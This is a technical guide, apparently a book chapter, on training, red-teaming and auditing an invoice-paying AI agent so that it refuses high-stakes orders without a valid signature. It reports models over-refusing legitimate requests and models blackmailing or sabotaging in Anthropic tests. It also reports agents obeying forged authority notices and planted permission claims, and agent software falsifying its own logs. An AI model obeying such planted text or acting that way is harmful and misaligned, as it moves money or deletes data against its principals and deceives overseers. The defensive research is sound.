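### Build the examples in pairs

The training data should consist mainly of pairs of examples that differ only in the verification result. The model should pay when the verification field shows a valid signature for the £48,000 payment, and hold the payment when the field is empty. A model that ignores the field will get one example in each pair wrong.

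*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test models. The researchers added a statement to an agent's context and labelled its source as trusted in one version and untrusted in the other. When the statement contradicted the right action, the label changed the actions of five open-weight models in 5.4% of cases. This low rate was acceptable because the rest of the context already contained enough reliable evidence to choose correctly. In a signature pair for a high-stakes action, however, the model should change its action every time.

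One of their cases shows that a model can fall back on outdated information when the reliable evidence is missing. A traveller had authorised two bags, but an out-of-date preference listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. An invoice agent with no signed order might similarly use the account number in the thief's email. Many of the examples with an empty field should therefore contain a tempting but unauthorised answer.

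The examples also need to cover cases where the right response is less obvious.

| Request | Verification result | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Look up when invoice 2291 is due | Missing | Do it |
| Pay Harlow £48,000 | Valid for this payment | Pay |
| Pay Harlow £48,000 | Missing | Hold and ask for a signature |
| Pay Harlow £48,000 | Expired yesterday | Hold and ask the director to sign again |
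| Pay Harlow £48,000 | Valid, but for a different account | Hold and report the difference |
| Pay Harlow £480,000 for a £48,000 invoice | Valid for £480,000 | Hold and ask whether she meant it |
| Delay one payment to Harlow by a day | Missing | Do it |

Without the low-stakes requests, the model might learn to require a signature for everything. The £480,000 order teaches it to question an obvious mistake even when the signature is valid. That example needs a counterpart, such as a correctly signed £480,000 order for a £480,000 invoice, or the model may start to question every large payment.

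Each pair should appear in several versions. Suppose the company pairs a valid result with each of three others (missing, expired and for a different account), and varies the stakes, the tone and the urgency, with two settings for each. That makes

3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 pairs

for each scenario, or 24,000 examples for 500 scenarios. A calm, polite request will then need a hold as often as a rude and urgent one, so the model can't pass by reacting to how the message sounds.

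Near misses, requests that look authorized but lack a valid signature, should make up a large share of the refusal examples. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Of the examples that taught them to perform badly, 80% had a wrong password and 20% had none. For *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), researchers generated forbidden requests that began with phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this". The equivalent for an invoice agent would be an email that copies the protected field word for word.

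### Score the decisions

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and gets a score for what it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here is an invented set of scores for high-stakes actions.

| | The instruction is valid | The instruction is not valid |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts | +1 | −20 |
| The model holds | −2 | +1 |

An obviously mistaken order counts as invalid here, even if the director signed it. Let c be the model's confidence that the instruction is valid. The average scores are

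acting: c − 20(1 − c) = 21c − 20

holding: −2c + (1 − c) = 1 − 3c

Acting scores better when 21c − 20 > 1 − 3c, or

c > 21/24 = 87.5%

If a model has learned to trust only the field, its confidence will usually be far above or below this threshold. The threshold matters for unclear cases, such as a signed order that might contain a mistake. Training pushes the model towards decisions that fit the formula, to the extent that its confidence is accurate, but the model doesn't work through the formula each time.

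The real costs are more lopsided than these scores. If a wrong payment loses £48,000 and a needless delay costs £40, the model should pay only if the payment is at least 99.92% likely to be right. But the gateway will block most of the model's mistakes, and a very large penalty could teach the model to hold everything. With a penalty of −20,000 instead of −20, the threshold would be about 99.99%, a level of confidence few models could reach.

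The mix of examples also matters. A model that held everything without reading the field would average +0.25 if only a quarter of the high-stakes instructions were valid, but −0.5 with matched pairs, where half are valid. A model that always decides correctly averages +1.

For low-stakes requests, acting should score +1 and holding −2 whatever the field contains.

### From secret words to permission labels

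*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) was an early attempt to train something similar. The "signature" was a secret word. When an authorised user asked to delete a file, a program replaced "delete" with "toeowx", and a fine-tuned model issued the deletion command only when the request contained that word. None of the simulated attacks succeeded. The model carried out all the signed commands in two of the test groups, but only 87% of the direct ones and 73% of those in various languages.

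The secret word lacks most of what makes a digital signature useful. It doesn't specify which file to delete, and anyone who learns it can reuse it. The simulated attackers did not know the word, so the test could not show how much damage a leak would do.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, trained models to answer medical questions only when the prompt contained a key of ten random tokens. They used preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

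loss = −log σ(β log[f(w)/f₀(w)] − β log[f(l)/f₀(l)])

Here w is the better reply and l the worse one, f is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and f₀ is the same probability under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training reacts to the difference. The loss falls as the model favours the better reply over the worse one more than the original model did.

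The detailed answer was the better reply when the key was present, and the refusal when it was absent. A company could likewise switch the better reply between "pay" and "hold" within each matched pair. The models refused every time Liu and colleagues tried a wrong key, but the test covered only ten keys of each length. Their key was fixed and distinguished only two levels of access. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the visible key with a subtle signal that software adds to the user's question. They describe their method as an extra layer of security rather than a complete defence.

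*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to the behaviour described here. The system prompt lists the permissions the user has and those each tool requires. The model must write out a comparison of the two and a decision before it answers or calls a tool. The training data included cases where the user's permissions were sufficient, were for something else, or were missing.

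The models refused nearly every unauthorised request and chose the right phone command in 94.5% to 96.1% of authorised cases. On questions about hazardous subjects, a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with a rival method, SudoLM, gave unauthorised answers 3.7% of the time when the user had no permission, but every time when the user had permission for a different subject. With Chain-of-Authorization, the rate for users with permission for a different subject was 0.14%. A company should therefore include in its training data plenty of examples in which the signature is valid but for a different payment.

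The written comparison also creates a risk. When Li, Liu and colleagues inserted a false mismatch into it, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, even though the user had permission. A thief who could insert a false match might obtain a payment in the same way.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading models have. The permissions described what a user could do in general, with no signed amount, payee or expiry date. **No published work appears to have trained a current leading model to refuse high-stakes instructions that lack a valid signature.** Designs that use real signatures, such as *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) and the one by Rajagopalan and Rao, leave the decision to software outside the model.

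Some evidence supports using both fine-tuning and a separate verification step. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would write database queries only for users with permission. A separate verification step let fewer forbidden queries through, while fine-tuning gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

### Teach the model which sources to obey

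The leading companies already train a related behaviour, which is to rank instructions by where they come from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared earlier models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out this order, from most to least authority:

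1. Root: fixed rules in the Model Spec itself
2. System: other rules from OpenAI
3. Developer: instructions from the company that built the application
4. User: instructions from the person using it
5. Guideline: defaults that context can override
6. No authority: tool results, the model's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text

An email that the invoice agent opens with a tool therefore has no authority, no matter who seems to have written it. A developer message is a better place for the verification result than an ordinary tool result, because the model is supposed to ignore instructions in tool results unless a higher-ranking instruction says otherwise. Another reason is that the application sets each message's role and the model can't change it.

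The ranking can't replace the signature. A clerk, the director and a thief who has logged in as the director all write as "user", although only one of them is allowed to order the £48,000 payment. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training beyond the usual three or four levels, which could help to distinguish directors from clerks, but the software would still have to establish who was writing.

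*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking under attack. Each task contained a simple high-ranking rule, such as never to reveal a PIN. A second model, with no safety training, wrote messages intended to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tested and improved them. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had broken the rule.

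After the training, the model followed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 94.1% of tests across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. People who could keep refining their attacks, for a bounty that was usually $510 per target, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The quality of the model's replies fell, however, and they beat those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

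This method suits signatures well because a program can check whether the model requested the payment and whether the field contained a matching order, without judging how persuasive the thief's email was.

SecAlign uses preference training to defend against prompt injection. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), it marks the boundary between instructions and data with special delimiters, removes those delimiters from untrusted text, and trains the model to prefer replies that follow the trusted instruction. SecAlign cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero and did almost as well against strong automated ones. However, the same paper presents attacks that exploit the model's architecture to break such defences. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that SecAlign also made models much less useful as agents, and that a revised method avoided most of that loss. A 70-billion-parameter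 model trained with the revised method kept attack success below 10% on every fixed set of attacks tested.

### How well current models resist injection

Results for leading models have improved quickly. In August 2026, TechRepublic reported OpenAI's figures for the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks in the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

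The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 scenarios with a web browser, no attack succeeded. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable because their tests and the number of attempts differ.

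A thief can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

1 − 0.9623²⁰ ≈ 54%

In practice, repeated attempts add less than this, because a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer's graphical interface without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a company should look for results from an environment like its own.

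Attacks also worked outside the usual test environments. OpenAI's automated attacker got an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

These tests measure only whether a model obeys planted text, so even a score of 0% would not show that it had learned to require a signature.

### Shortcuts and needless refusals

A model can score well in training by learning something simpler than the intended rule. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Attacks in such training data often come at the end of the prompt, so the models learned to distrust whatever came last.

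The researchers gave these models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with the StruQ defence refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before that training, it refused the second 4% of the time. Adding one word common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell by up to 40%.

They describe the cause in terms of information. A shortcut is attractive when

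I(surface feature; label) ≫ I(intent; label)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and the label says whether an example is an attack. With matched pairs, tone and urgency reveal nothing about whether to pay, because each appears equally often with both answers. The same should be true of position, length, subject and words such as "override". Otherwise the invoice agent may refuse a genuine order because it came at the end of a long email thread.

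If the protected field contains "valid" in every training example where the model should pay, the model may learn to look for that word and ignore the account number. The examples with valid signatures for other payments are meant to prevent this.

Models may also learn to refuse whenever a subject seems sensitive. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was told to reveal the subject of a meeting to anyone who gave the phrase "BlueMarineShores", but refused a user who gave exactly that phrase. GPT-4o is old now, but newer models have related problems. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its programming agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

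Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden in their training data, to keep the model from learning to refuse whenever a password appeared. When they left these requests out, the model's resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But testing only its resistance to attack would have missed the drop in its score for avoiding needless refusals, from 95.0% to 83.1%, and in its helpfulness score in safety tests, from 77.3% to 61.3%.

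### Passing the test without learning the rule

Even if the training examples are varied, the model may behave well only in situations that resemble them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which the assistant behaved well.

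| Training data | Size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar stories with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar stories in which the assistant also discussed its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More stories of the second kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |

Adding the reasons worked much better than showing good behaviour alone. But training on stories so close to the tests reduced misconduct on those tests without reducing it on separate tests of other behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

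A different dataset generalised better. In it, a user faced a difficult ethical choice and the assistant gave careful advice. The model did as well on the original tests with 3 million tokens of these conversations as with 85 million tokens of the stories, and it did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misconduct rate was 19%.

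A company could apply this by training the model on conversations in which it advises people about signatures. For example, a clerk might say that the director is on a flight, the supplier is angry and the email looks genuine, and ask whether to pay. A good answer would explain that an email can't show who sent it, suggest calling Harlow on a known number, and offer to prepare the payment for signing. The model might then apply the same reasoning to an action not mentioned in the training data, such as exporting the customer database. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works for signatures.

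Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick that gets past a model's safeguards. Comparing a payment with a protected field is a fairly narrow task, so matched pairs may teach it well. The explanations are more likely to help with the broader skill of recognising that a new kind of request also needs a signature.

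## Test and audit the refusals

A company with a gateway and a suitably trained model still has to find out whether they refuse the right instructions. It should first test them in a copy of the system that has test keys and a fake bank. Once the agent handles real money, the company needs records that let someone else check the refusals.

### Seventy-two combinations

The test orders should cover six signature states, because each can reveal a different mistake.

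| Signature state | Test order | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The finance director's test key signs this exact payment | The checks are so strict that nothing gets through |
| Absent | An email in her name with no signature | The gateway skips the check when the signature field is empty |
| Forged | A tester signs with his own key and enters her name | The gateway checks the signature but not whose key made it |
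| Expired | An order that ran out a minute ago | The gateway misreads the time zone |
| Replayed | A paid order, presented again to another copy of the gateway | The copies don't share a list of used numbers |
| Valid for another action | An order for Harlow's old account, attached to a payment to the new one | The gateway never compares the order with the request |

The company should test each state with a payment, a deletion and a permission change, since different code may handle them. It should also vary the pressure on the agent. Four useful versions are a plain request, an urgent order from someone senior, a message that the signature rule is suspended today, and an instruction in the middle of a routine to-do list. That makes

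6 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations

The last two kinds of pressure are easy to overlook because they don't look much like attacks. In one of Leong's tests, the agent had read-only access and the user asked it to delete something. When a planted record claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, the models tried to delete in 53 of 150 trials. A record that only gave a good reason for the deletion had no effect. An older model, GPT-4.1-mini, made 50 of the 53 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, resisted three of four disguised attacks but followed the other in 69.3% of trials. In that attack, the order to delete was the third item in a dull list of tasks.

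### Keep three scores

The company should keep separate scores for the model, the gateway and the legitimate work:

attempt rate = unauthorised requests on which the model tried to act / all unauthorised requests

block rate = attempts the gateway blocked / all unauthorised attempts

completion rate = authorised tasks finished / all authorised tasks

Suppose the model tries to act on 12 of 300 unauthorised requests, the gateway blocks all 12, and the agent finishes 70 of 100 properly signed tasks. A report that no unauthorised request succeeded would be accurate, but it would leave out the 12 the model tried to act on and the 30 signed tasks the agent didn't finish.

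A task should count as finished only when all of it is done. Leong counted an authorised clean-up as a success once the model had deleted any of the right files, so a partly finished clean-up could pass.

The model's own words are a poor substitute for these scores. Leong first searched responses for words such as "fabricated", and concluded that GPT-4.1-mini had recognised a fake claim of authority in 98.7% of trials while deleting the files in 99.3%. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two other models judge the full responses, the judges found such recognition in at most 1 of 150 responses. A typical response, which the word search had counted as detecting the fake, said there was "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim".

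Crashes can also be mistaken for refusals. In another of Leong's experiments, all 500 trials of GPT-5.5 failed because the service rejected a setting, and the software recorded each failure as a decision not to delete. A valid rerun also produced no deletions, so the original result happened to be correct.

### Refusing everything is not resistance

If a model can't carry out an authorised deletion, its refusal of a forged one isn't evidence that it can tell the two apart. Leong gave models a planted notice that ordered a forbidden deletion, then tested the same models with authorised deletions in the same message layout. These are three of the results.

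| Model | Forbidden deletions attempted, of 250 | Authorised deletions attempted, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 127 | 50 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview both have perfect attack scores, but only GPT-4.1's score is good evidence that it can recognise invalid orders. Both scores come from conversations that ended with a tool's output. When the conversation ended with a user message instead, Gemini attempted 26 of the 50 authorised deletions. The company should therefore test its agent with valid and invalid orders in the same format, preferably the one used in real work.

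### One set of trials, three attack rates

Leong also tested 29 models with 50 wordings of the forged notice that conflicts with an instruction to preserve a folder, which gave 14,294 usable trials. The average rate of harmful deletions depended on how they were defined.

| What counts as a harmful deletion | Average rate | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The request names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 of 29 |
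| The request would delete the protected folder, directly or with a larger folder that contains it | 12.9% | 13 of 29 |
| Any request to delete | 20.2% | 16 of 29 |

Leong chose the narrowest rule before collecting the data, and the first version of the paper reported only the figure from that rule. The rule missed 1,659 trials in which the model asked to delete the larger folder that contained the protected one. On a real computer, that would normally have destroyed the protected folder too. The 12.9% figure better measures the harm that matters, but Leong chose its rule after seeing the results, and the software only simulated the deletions.

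A payment test can go wrong in the same way. If it counts only a single transfer of £48,000 to the thief's account, it will miss four transfers of £12,000, or a change to the supplier directory that sends him next month's payment. Before running the test, the company should list every outcome that would benefit the thief, and afterwards it should check the fake bank's accounts.

### Repeat the tests after updates

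A supplier can change a model without changing its name. Leong found that GPT-5.2 obeyed a forged notice in 0% of trials in July 2026, 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% two days later. Those tests differed in other ways, so the change in the model may not explain all of the difference. In a closer comparison, with the same type of attack and system prompt, GPT-4.1 attempted a deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the supplier's servers and 1 of 126 on another.

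The company should rerun its tests whenever the model, the system prompt or the tools change. It should also run a smaller set of tests regularly, because it may not hear about every change. Some suppliers return a code that identifies the server version, and the company should save this code with each test result.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent gets through 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that would be

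0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

After 300 independent trials with no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after n such trials is roughly 3/n, so getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Of the 72 combinations, 60 have an invalid or missing signature. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly across them gives 50 each. If the agent fails none, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% for the whole mix but about 6% for any one combination. An agent could therefore have a serious weakness with, say, permission changes that have expired signatures and still pass. The company can put more of its trials into the combinations where a failure could harm it most.

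The 12 blocked attempts in the earlier example provide even less evidence about the gateway, since a gateway that let through a fifth of bad requests would still have a 7% chance of blocking 12 in a row. The company should test the gateway directly with many different bad orders, which doesn't require a model. Sending the same order 3,000 times would be pointless because ordinary software usually gives the same answer each time.

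Repetition is a problem when testing models too, so the company will learn more from 50 different emails than from one email sent 50 times. Leong found that no forged memory or tool result succeeded in 10,245 responses once unsigned text was removed. If those were independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.03%. But they were repeats of a few prompts and covered only 74 combinations of model and scenario. Counting each combination once raises the limit to 4%.

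### Attackers who adapt

These limits apply only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. A thief can keep changing his email until something works, then use that version every time.

Leong's results for GPT-5.5 show how misleading a perfect score against one attack can be. A forged notice full of official-sounding headers failed in all 119 trials, which would put the upper limit on its success rate at about 2.5%. In the same session, a calm request to clear temporary files worked 84% of the time, and a version of that request claiming that other people had already agreed worked in all 150 trials.

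So the company also needs people who try to beat the system and can change their approach after each refusal. They should know whatever a thief could find out, such as supplier names and the wording of the agent's replies. They report how much time and how many attempts they needed, and what they got. If they find nothing in two weeks, that is useful to know, but the company can't calculate a failure rate from it.

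### What to record

For each high-stakes request, the gateway should record at least the following.

| Field | Entry for the £48,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The signed order or the unsigned email, and how it arrived |
| Verification result | The signature state, the key and the version of the payment rules |
| Proposed action | The account and amount that the model requested |
| Executed action | The account and amount that the bank confirms, or "none" |
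| Reason for refusal | The check that failed |
| Exception | Who allowed it, under which emergency rule, and who reviewed it |

The log needs separate fields for the proposed and executed actions because a difference between them may mean that something changed the payment after the model requested it. Both fields need the full account number. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a September draft standard for agent identity requires logs to contain the requested action but doesn't require details such as the recipient. A log with only the required information would show that the agent paid an invoice but not where the money went.

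Zhao also argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes them. "The director approves every large payment" is too vague. A better claim is "Every payment above £7,700 that the agent made in March had the director's valid signature over the account and amount, under version 14 of the rules." A single payment without a signed order disproves this, if the record of signed orders is complete. To confirm it, an auditor has to match every such payment on the bank statement to a signed order. If the company has lost a day of records, it may be impossible to tell whether the claim is true for that day.

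European law won't settle these details. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao notes, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another. Whether an invoice agent counts as high-risk depends on its use.

### A log that someone else can check

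The usual way to make changes to a log detectable is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before:

hash of entry n = H(entry n || hash of entry n − 1)

If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a hash-chained gateway log in which the encrypted contents of old entries can also be erased without breaking the chain, which is useful when the log contains personal data.

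An administrator who controls the log could still rewrite it and recalculate every hash. The gateway can make such a rewrite detectable by sending its latest hash to an outside auditor each evening. Any later change to that day's entries, or to earlier ones, would then produce a hash that doesn't match the auditor's.

However, a hash chain doesn't prove that the entries were true or complete when they were recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made an agent's software falsify its own record in 28 runs by leaving out one of the model's replies or inventing a sentence. The software's hash chain passed every check. In 19 of 28 runs without any tampering, the record kept by SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, omitted tool calls that the model had made.

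People often miss such gaps even when they read carefully. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. Comparing the record with a second one, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

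For an invoice agent, the bank statement is such a record. When the company compares the statement with the gateway's records each week, it should include the agent's log and look for records with no matching payment as well as unrecorded payments.

Matching each payment to one order, by its single-use number, exposes errors that comparing totals would miss. If the company pays Harlow £900 twice on one order and never pays another £900 order, the total will still be right. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in bills for AI services, which can count one genuine receipt twice and omit another.

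### Signed tool calls and receipts

Some model suppliers now sign part of what their models produce. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined four suppliers' documentation from May 2026 and found signing at two, Anthropic and Google's Vertex AI. OpenAI checked the format of tool calls and AWS Bedrock kept audit logs, but neither signed the calls. Ansari rated the signing feature ready for use, while a second rater put it one step lower on a four-step scale.

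Despite the phrase "signed tool calls", these signatures only let a supplier check its own model's earlier output. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning so that when the company's software sends it back in the next request, Anthropic can tell that Claude wrote it. Google's signature can also cover tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. Ansari says that no supplier yet offers signatures that an outsider could verify. The company therefore can't use them to prove to its bank what the model requested, let alone that the director ordered it.

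A receipt records what happened when a tool ran, and how far it can be trusted depends on who signs it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software running the agent signs the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. If the model reports five results and the receipt records three, the company can detect the error. But anyone who controls that software can produce false receipts.

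*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. For the £48,000 payment, that service would be the bank. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then publish the encrypted receipt in a public log that others can monitor. A thief who had taken over the company's systems could not forge the bank's receipt.

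But he might avoid creating one by sending the money through a service that issues no receipts. Figuera acknowledges this, and that a service could conspire with whoever runs the agent. The bigger obstacle for now is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Until they do, a statement that the company downloads directly from its bank provides much of the same evidence.

### A scanner for AP2

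Companies that use AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, may eventually be able to automate part of this testing. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that works out which of their 48 threats apply to a system and then looks for them in three ways. Fixed rules examine the code and settings. A language model compares how roles such as the shopping agent and the merchant interpret the same transaction. Other checks use a model to attack a temporary copy of the system.

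Aviv and colleagues evaluated the scanner on the test system they had built for their attacks. The 18 test cases each paired a known threat with one of four ways of installing AP2. They ran the scanner five times in each of seven configurations: with all three methods, with each one removed, and with each one alone.

| Way of installing AP2 | Threats in the test | Share found with all three methods |
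|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers for buyer and merchant | 5 | 80% |
| Several agents on each side | 5 | 60% |
| Marketplace | 2 | 50% |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 100% |

Each method found at least one threat that the other two missed, which is a good reason to use all three. Together they still missed four of the 18 cases. One of the four, in the version with several agents on each side, was false information planted for the agent to read before signing. The invoice thief does something similar, so a scan that finds no threats would not rule out his attack.

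Aviv and colleagues also have not measured false alarms, but they plan to when public deployments exist. A scanner that reported every threat every time would have scored 100% on this test. The same team chose the threats, built the test system and wrote the scanner, so the scanner could do worse on someone else's system.

### Warning signs in live use

Once the agent is at work, these changes deserve a closer look.

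| Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | Signing takes too long, or someone has learned to claim an emergency |
| Approvals take two or three seconds | The director has stopped reading the screen |
| Many payments fall just below the threshold | Someone is splitting them to avoid a signature |
| The model attempts more blocked actions after an update | The new version is easier to fool |
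| A key signs orders late at night | Someone else may have it |
| Refusals stop altogether | Everyone signs correctly, or the check no longer runs |

The company can test whether the gateway still checks signatures by sending it a daily order, with an invalid signature, to pay a penny into one of the company's own accounts. If the penny arrives, someone should stop the agent.

Leong proposes no numerical alarm levels because the research hasn't tested any. A company can set its own after a few normal months. If it usually has two exceptions a month and they occur independently, chance would produce six or more in only about one month in 60. Six exceptions would justify asking why, though there may be a harmless explanation, such as both people who can sign being on holiday.

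The comparison with the bank statement will also show whether work is moving to tools that the gateway doesn't cover. If the gateway handled 400 payments in March and 310 in April, but the bank statement shows 400 for both months, 90 of April's payments went out without a signature check.
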